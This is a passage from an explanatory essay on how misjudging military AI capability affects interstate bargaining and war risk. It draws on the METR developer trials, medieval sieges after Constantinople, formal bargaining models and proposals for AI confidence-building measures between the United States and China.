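The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI might explain some of the difference. The results also concern people who use such systems, and apply only weakly to a president. A cadet could see from the aircraft's wings and tail that the AI was wrong, but a president who receives an estimate of the chance of winning a war has no comparable evidence to check it against.

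### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can use a system every day and still misjudge whether it helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

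The programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect, even though each task took only about two hours and they recorded their own time. A general would find it much harder to judge how AI had changed a campaign. Still, the trial was small and the programmers used models that are now long out of date, so it provides useful evidence about people's judgement but almost none about today's AI.

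Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that in a second trial, which began in August 2025, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. Ten programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

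Later evidence also points to real gains, though people may still exaggerate them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

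METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have made them too low. A military could likewise underestimate its strength if it still judged its software by a failed exercise long after the software had improved.

### When a state underrates its own AI

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* places the trust gap, in which a technology works better than people believe, in the middle of a life cycle. Users first trust the machine too much and stop looking for errors. Horowitz cites the crews of American Patriot missile batteries who, in 2003, relied on a system that had mistaken friendly aircraft for enemies. Accidents and disappointments then reduce people's trust while the technology continues to improve. With enough experience, people's opinion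 of the technology moves closer to how well it works.

Not every technology goes through this. Horowitz notes that DVD players improved steadily and people's expectations rose with them. An accident can also send an organisation back to distrust after it has started to learn. The last stage may be especially hard to reach with military AI, because experience with one model may be a poor guide to the model that replaces it a month later.

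Horowitz wrote about nuclear stability and doesn't apply the cycle to bargaining, but the basic model shows how the cycle might affect it. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, war costs each of them 0.1, and each can misjudge its own chance of winning by 0.15.

| A's view of its own chances | B's view of its own chances | Shares for A that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too high | None |
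| Too high | Too low | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Too low | Too low | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If both states are in the early, enthusiastic period, they overrate themselves and can't agree on a deal. If both underrate themselves, they can agree more easily than if they knew the truth. If one overrates itself and the other underrates itself by the same amount, they agree about the odds and reach a deal that favours the overconfident side. A state that underrates its own AI therefore tends to lose territory or influence rather than end up at war.

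A state's mistake about its own AI can still cause a war when the balance of power is changing. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of winning today and sees B's AI improving. A thinks its software is useless and expects its chance to fall to 0.3, but the software would keep it at 0.5. War now seems to be worth 0.4 to A, while a later deal in the middle of the new bargaining range would bring only 0.3. If A can't trust B to keep to today's terms, it may attack to avoid a decline that would not have happened.

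B could have a similar fear. Suppose A has good software that its generals refuse to use, and B's spies realise how good it is. A's chance of winning is 0.5 without the software, but it will rise to 0.7 once the generals change their minds. B can get 0.4 by fighting now, and a later deal would leave it with between 0.2 and 0.4. The generals' distrust would then give B a reason to attack before they start using the software.

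### Don't militaries distrust new systems?

Armies have a reputation for clinging to familiar equipment, which might seem to protect them from overrating AI. The West Point study gives this some support. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets also rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

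But the officers who distrust a system may not be the people who decide on war. A president might hear about the system from the minister who championed it, and never from the sergeant who switches it off whenever it rains. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models also applies regardless of what its officers think of them.

People who distrust new weapons can also trust old ones too much. A general who thinks drones are a fad may be sure that tanks will win the war, and so overrate the army's chances just as a drone enthusiast would.

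Cautious officers are also likely to doubt the enemy's new weapons. If both militaries dismiss A's drones, they agree about the odds and the two states can make a deal, though A may get less than its real strength would justify. The risk of war is greater when A's leaders trust the drones and B's officers don't. B's doubts can then do as much to prevent a deal as A's enthusiasm.

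## Can demonstrations or disclosure bring the estimates together?

If A's leaders trust their new drones and B's officers doubt them, a war in which the drones do well might settle the disagreement. Political scientists call such a battle or war a demonstration point, because it shows all observers what a new weapon can do. A government could also try to do this in peacetime by testing its weapons in public or publishing test results. Either approach can bring the two sides' estimates closer together, but only if the evidence is clear and both sides see it.

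### Cannons at Constantinople

Tchaouchev (2025) tested this idea on the sieges of medieval Europe, in a paper that shares the title *Learning When to Fight* with the one by Gibilisco and colleagues. A siege was slow and expensive for both sides, so attackers and defenders almost always negotiated first. They were more likely to settle on a surrender if they agreed on how long the walls would hold.

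Europeans had used cannons since at least 1326, but the early ones were inaccurate and sometimes exploded. One fifteenth-century German gunner who fired three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome to show that he wasn't using witchcraft. By the early 1440s, better gunpowder and longer barrels had made cannons powerful enough to break castle walls, but many commanders didn't realise this.

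In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople after a siege of 53 days. His army fired more than 5,000 shots from up to 70 cannons at land walls that no besieging army had breached in a thousand years. The cannons were no more advanced than western European ones, but the Ottomans used them better, aiming groups of three or more at the same point and firing so steadily that the defenders couldn't repair the damage.

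Witnesses and refugees carried the story west, and commanders took note. Philip the Good, duke of Burgundy, added hundreds of gunners to an army he was planning. At Bamburgh Castle in northern England in 1464, the besiegers lined up their guns in view of the garrison and threatened to behead one defender for each shot that damaged the wall.

Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges between 1443 and 1463, each confirmed by at least two sources. News travelled with people and goods, so the study uses the cost of the cheapest transport route from Constantinople to each Catholic diocese to measure how early people there heard the details. Moving goods by land cost about eight times as much as by sea, so by this measure ports on Italy's east coast are close to Constantinople and much of northern Europe is very far away.

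The study then compares how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant places. In the ten years after the city fell, a diocese one standard deviation closer (equivalent to about 2,400 kilometres by sea) had about one siege fewer than it would otherwise have had, a drop of 80%. Over the first five years, the drop was 94%, or 0.9 sieges. The difference faded after about 1458, which makes sense if the whole continent had heard the news by then.

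### Other explanations for the fall in sieges

States near the Ottoman Empire don't seem to have stopped fighting each other in order to unite against it. Three popes in a row failed to organise a crusade, and the king of Naples attacked Genoa with galleys that the papacy had bought for one. Tchaouchev also found that the number of wars didn't fall near Constantinople.

France might have provided an earlier demonstration when it used cannons to retake Normandy and Gascony from the English, but sieges didn't become rarer near either region. The end of the Hundred Years' War in 1453 reduced sieges in France, while the civil wars that followed increased them in England. Leaving both countries out of the analysis didn't change the conclusion.

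The evidence is fairly weak. The ten-year result is significant only at the 10% level, so a difference this large could appear by chance up to one time in ten if distance had no effect. It rests on 131 of Europe's 669 dioceses, because the method can't use places that had no sieges. Nearer and more distant places may also have been on different trends before 1453, although a year-by-year check showed little sign of this. Greek refugees had reached England by 1455, so it's a little surprising that distance still made a difference three years later.

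A bigger problem for bargaining theory is that sieges became rarer but wars didn't. Tchaouchev suggests that defenders who knew their walls would fall marched out to fight in the open, where cannons were less useful. If so, this knowledge may have changed where armies fought more than whether they did.

Agreement about cannons may not be the only reason sieges declined. Before a siege, attackers usually didn't know how much food the defenders had stored, but that matters much less if the walls will fall within a day. A very one-sided weapon could therefore prevent sieges by making the defenders' secrets less important. AI that left two rivals evenly matched wouldn't have this effect.

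### How clear the evidence has to be

In the drone example, two conflicting secret tests, each right 80% of the time, left A putting its chance of winning at 0.62 and B putting it at 0.38, so no deal satisfied both. Suppose a third country then uses the same drones in a war, and everyone sees them do well. Whether this helps depends on how reliable a guide that war is:

| How often such a demonstration is right | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Deals both would accept |
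|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.41 | None |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.47 | Almost none |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

Both estimates rise, but B's rises more because B had more to learn. If only A had seen the war, its estimate would have risen to 0.68 while B's stayed at 0.38, widening the gap between them.

A demonstration can also start a disagreement. Suppose both sides had begun by giving the drones only a 10% chance of working. Even with conflicting secret test results, A would have put its chance of winning at 0.42 and B would have put A's chance at 0.31, which is close enough for a deal. Success in a public test that is right 90% of the time would raise the initial 10% to 50%, and the same secret results would then lead to estimates of 0.62 and 0.38. The risk of war over a weapon that almost everyone has dismissed may therefore be highest just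 after the weapon's first public success.

### When better information raises the risk

In Fey's model of noisy news, the rival already knows who is likely to win, and only the state making the demand has anything to learn. The earlier example had one piece of news. Suppose instead that the state gets five, each good or bad, and that war costs each side 0.05. Without any news, the chance of war is 90%. With it, Fey's formulas give these results:

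| Pieces of good news out of five | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | Just over 90% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 61% |

Each row is equally likely, so the news raises the risk half the time, although the average risk falls to about 84%. If the losses from war were small enough, the risk would rise in every case except the one where all five pieces of news are good. The risk can rise even though the state always ends up less uncertain than it began. As in the earlier example, bad news makes the state lower its demand by too little.

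Letting the state make an earlier offer doesn't help. Fey shows that the rival would always refuse it, because the state would expect only a weak rival to accept and would therefore ask for too much. But with enough news, the risk of war falls to zero.

Fey's model doesn't contradict the siege study. The study measured an average effect, and the average risk falls in this example too. The news from Constantinople was also unusually clear and reached both attackers and defenders. A government that watches a few skirmishes abroad, or gets a vague intelligence report about its rival, is closer to the situation in Fey's model.

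### Learning by fighting

Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) treats war as a continuation of bargaining. One state makes an offer, and the other can accept it or fight another round, which carries some risk that one side will collapse. A refusal suggests that the state refusing is strong or can bear the costs of fighting, so the next offer tends to be better. Battle results also provide evidence when the uncertainty is about who would win, but when it is only about costs, the states have to rely on refusals.

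How long this takes depends on how much each battle shows. Suppose that when the war starts, A puts the probability that its software works at 0.62 and B puts it at 0.38. A wins each battle 60% of the time if the software works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If they learn only from the battles, one side must get three victories ahead before any deal suits both, which takes about eight battles on average. If the figures were 80% and 20%, a single battle would be enough.

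Powell's account is somewhat reassuring about wars that start because of a disagreement over AI, since the fighting should eventually reduce the disagreement. But the software may change during the war, and then the two sides can learn little about later battles from early ones.

### Do lessons about AI last?

The lesson of Constantinople stayed useful for decades because walls that could resist cannons took a long time to design and even longer to build. Countermeasures to software can arrive much sooner. Russia adapted its jamming to American guided shells within weeks, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models means the software itself will keep changing.

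Suppose that after a war, everyone puts the chance that A's drones work at 95%. Each month, there is a 10% chance that a new model or a new jammer makes the evidence from the war worthless and returns the estimate to 50%. After six months, the estimate is down to 74%, and two secret tests with conflicting results could again rule out a deal. After a year, it is 63%.

Lessons about how to use a weapon probably last longer than lessons about its performance. Europeans mostly learned tactics from the Ottomans, such as concentrating fire on one point, which still worked as cannons improved. Armies that watched the wars in Iran and Ukraine may likewise have learned how to organise a targeting staff or a drone unit around AI, even though the models used there are already out of date. But such lessons do little to help two rivals judge which of them would win, especially if both have learned the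 same ones.

### Why not publish the test results?

A state can't credibly reveal what it doesn't know. If state A has never tested its drones, it has no results to show, and state B may wonder whether A is hiding bad results.

Suppose A can prove a good test result but can't prove that it hasn't run a test. If its drones had passed a test, A would publish the result, so silence means that A either ran no test or ran one that went badly. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A ran a reliable test, then after A's silence it should give the drones only a one in six chance of working. B would then put A's chance of winning at 0.37. If A has in fact run no test, it puts its own chance at 0.5 and values war at 0.4, so it would rather fight than accept a share of 0.37. If B put the chance of a test at only 50%, it would estimate A's chance of winning at 0.43, and offering A that share would keep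 the peace.

A public test would avoid this problem by giving A and B the same information at the same time. But A has little reason to run one, and B, which would benefit most, can't. In the low-uncertainty case of the model by Gibilisco and colleagues, B makes the offer, so after a public test it could offer A exactly what war would be worth to A. This would prevent war, but A would get only 0.31 on average, compared with 0.44 from a cheap secret test.

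The state that demonstrates a weapon also designs the test, so it can make the weapon look better than it is. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* covers the Homing Overlay Experiments, in which the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead with an interceptor in the early 1980s. In 1994 congressional auditors reported that the army had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close to it, so that a near miss would look like a hit to the Soviet Union. The army had dropped the plan before its one successful test in 1984, but it had heated the target to make it easier to find. A rival watching a demonstration of AI-guided drones would have similar reasons for doubt, and the software would be harder to inspect than a warhead.

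### Why strong states hide their strength

A state that knows its AI is excellent may still prefer to hide this from its rival. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea to the Chinese border. It issued warnings, but moved its army into Korea so secretly that American commanders expected to face about 70,000 Chinese soldiers when there were more than 300,000. Soldiers who had to march by day were ordered to stand still if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot any man who disobeyed. If China had shown its army, it might have persuaded the Americans to stop, but it would have lost the advantage of surprise.

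*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains this as a conflict between bargaining and fighting. A strong state wants its rival to know its strength during negotiations but to be unprepared if the talks fail.

Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning if its software works and B is unprepared, but only 0.5 if B buys more jammers before the war starts. If the software doesn't work, A's chances are 0.4 and 0.35. The jammers cost B 0.1, so they're worth buying only if B thinks the software has more than a one in three chance of working. A's war cost is 0.1 as usual, so an A with working software values war at 0.6 if B doubts the software and 0.4 if B believes in it.

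In Slantchev's model, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse deal to keep the advantage of surprise if war comes. Historians disagree about what China wanted in 1950. Some think it was eager to fight, and if so, it had no reason to warn anyone. Either way, a government shouldn't assume that a rival's AI is poor just because the rival hasn't demonstrated it.

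Some capabilities are safer to reveal than others. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it with something similar and if the rival may be unable to counter it. A flaw that A has found in B's air-defence software meets neither condition, because there may be no other flaw like it and B could fix it within days of learning about it. A's ability to produce a million cheap drones is safer to reveal, since B can't do much about it quickly.

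States are likely to reveal the parts of their AI forces that are already fairly easy to judge and to hide the parts that cause the most disagreement, such as cyberattacks and methods for getting past jamming.

Lindsay draws a similar conclusion for military AI in general. Many plans for using it depend on speed and surprise, which disclosure would spoil. But a rival that doesn't know AI has made a state stronger may demand too much or not be deterred. He adds that a state reveals little about its willingness to suffer losses by displaying automated weapons. A government might send drones because they work best or because it can't face casualties, and its enemy can't tell which.

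AI may also make military strength harder to hide. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that better software for analysing intelligence could let governments judge each other's forces more accurately. That seems plausible for ships, aircraft and troop movements, which satellites can photograph. Such analysis would help less in judging a rival's software.

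### Shared test standards

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or giving notice of military movements, that rivals take to lower the risk of a war neither intends. The United States and the Soviet Union developed many of them after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Most were meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings rather than misjudgments about who would win a war.

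Shared test standards come closest to dealing with misjudged strength. CNAS proposes international standards for testing military AI. Governments might agree, for example, on how much jamming a drone should face before its hit rate counts as evidence. Such standards would mainly reduce misplaced confidence, because a ministry would find it harder to treat a good result in easy conditions as proof. They would do less to bring private estimates together, since each side could follow the standard and still keep its results secret.

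CNAS stresses the risk that better testing could give a rival more reliable weapons. Cheaper and better tests could also encourage secret learning, with the risks that Gibilisco and colleagues describe. And if the standard left out an important countermeasure, everyone who followed it would make the same mistake.

Rivals have no common standard for military AI. The closest thing is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for rigorous testing but doesn't specify any tests. By early 2026, 60 countries had endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Newer commitments have drawn less support. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that 85 countries attended a later international summit on military AI, but only 35 signed the summit's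 final document.

A smaller step would be for a military to publish how it tests its AI but not the results. CNAS compares this with how the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps each of its own reviews secret. If B could see that A tests all its systems thoroughly, B would be less likely to assume wrongly that A doesn't know its own strength. When the costs of war are high compared with the uncertainty, this could get A a better offer and make war less likely. However, the Pentagon recently took its unclassified test reports off its website.

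### Outside evaluation

An evaluator who doesn't build the system, sell it or depend on its budget has less reason to overrate it. Outside evaluation can therefore reduce misplaced confidence even if only the owner sees the report. The United States has adopted a version of this for general-purpose models, through agreements with AI developers for tests in classified settings. But because these tests are secret from China, they may make the American government better informed without bringing the two governments' estimates closer.

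An evaluator could bring the two sides' private estimates closer together only if both sides trusted it and saw its findings. A public verdict that was right at least 80% of the time would work like the demonstration in the drone example, and would leave room for a deal even after two conflicting secret tests. The evaluator could report only a broad result and keep the details secret.

No government has publicly agreed to have its military AI tested by an evaluator its rival trusts. An evaluator with enough access to judge the software might leak it or reveal its weaknesses. The government could supply a worse version than the one it planned to use, or replace the model soon after the test. This kind of evaluation seems more realistic for defensive systems, and for allies who need to know how much they can rely on each other.

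### Notice of autonomous deployments

States could tell each other before sending autonomous ships, aircraft or vehicles into disputed areas. They could also mark these machines to show how much they do without a human operator. CNAS compares this with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. The other pilot can see the missiles themselves, but a marking is only a claim about autonomy, which an observer might misunderstand even if it were true.

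Notice of this kind doesn't address any of the four conditions directly, since knowing that a ship steers itself doesn't show how well it fights. Notice would help more if it also covered large trials and exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce major exercises in advance. A similar rule for trials of military AI would address secret learning, because B would at least know that A had run a trial. But B might also use the notice to watch the trial, which could lead A to move its most useful tests indoors or into simulations.

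There is no such agreement for AI. The United States and China have older agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but CNAS notes that incidents have continued despite them.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set rules for how their warships should behave near each other and provided for regular talks about problems. The new one would cover military systems that use machine learning and encourage states to share information about where they deploy these systems. One advantage is that a rival would not need to inspect a drone's code to see whether it follows the rules.

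The agreement would mainly reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. A country would find it hard to prove that a software failure was an accident, but Horowitz thinks an established habit of sharing information would make its explanation more believable. He expects modest benefits, mostly in peacetime, and says the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

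Disclosing malfunctions wouldn't help two governments agree on who would win a war. At most, it might stop them from judging a whole force by one malfunction. A state could also use such disclosures to disguise probing, by sending in a drone to see how its rival's defences responded and then blaming a software fault. In the CSIS war games, players who knew nothing about a rival's AI often chose moves that would test it.

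The agreement was still a proposal in Horowitz's article, but the United States and China have since taken a step towards part of it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Shortly before the summit, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports.

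Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement and wouldn't change the balance of AI power. Without verification, neither government has to reveal how well its weapons work, which may be why both could accept the arrangements. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.
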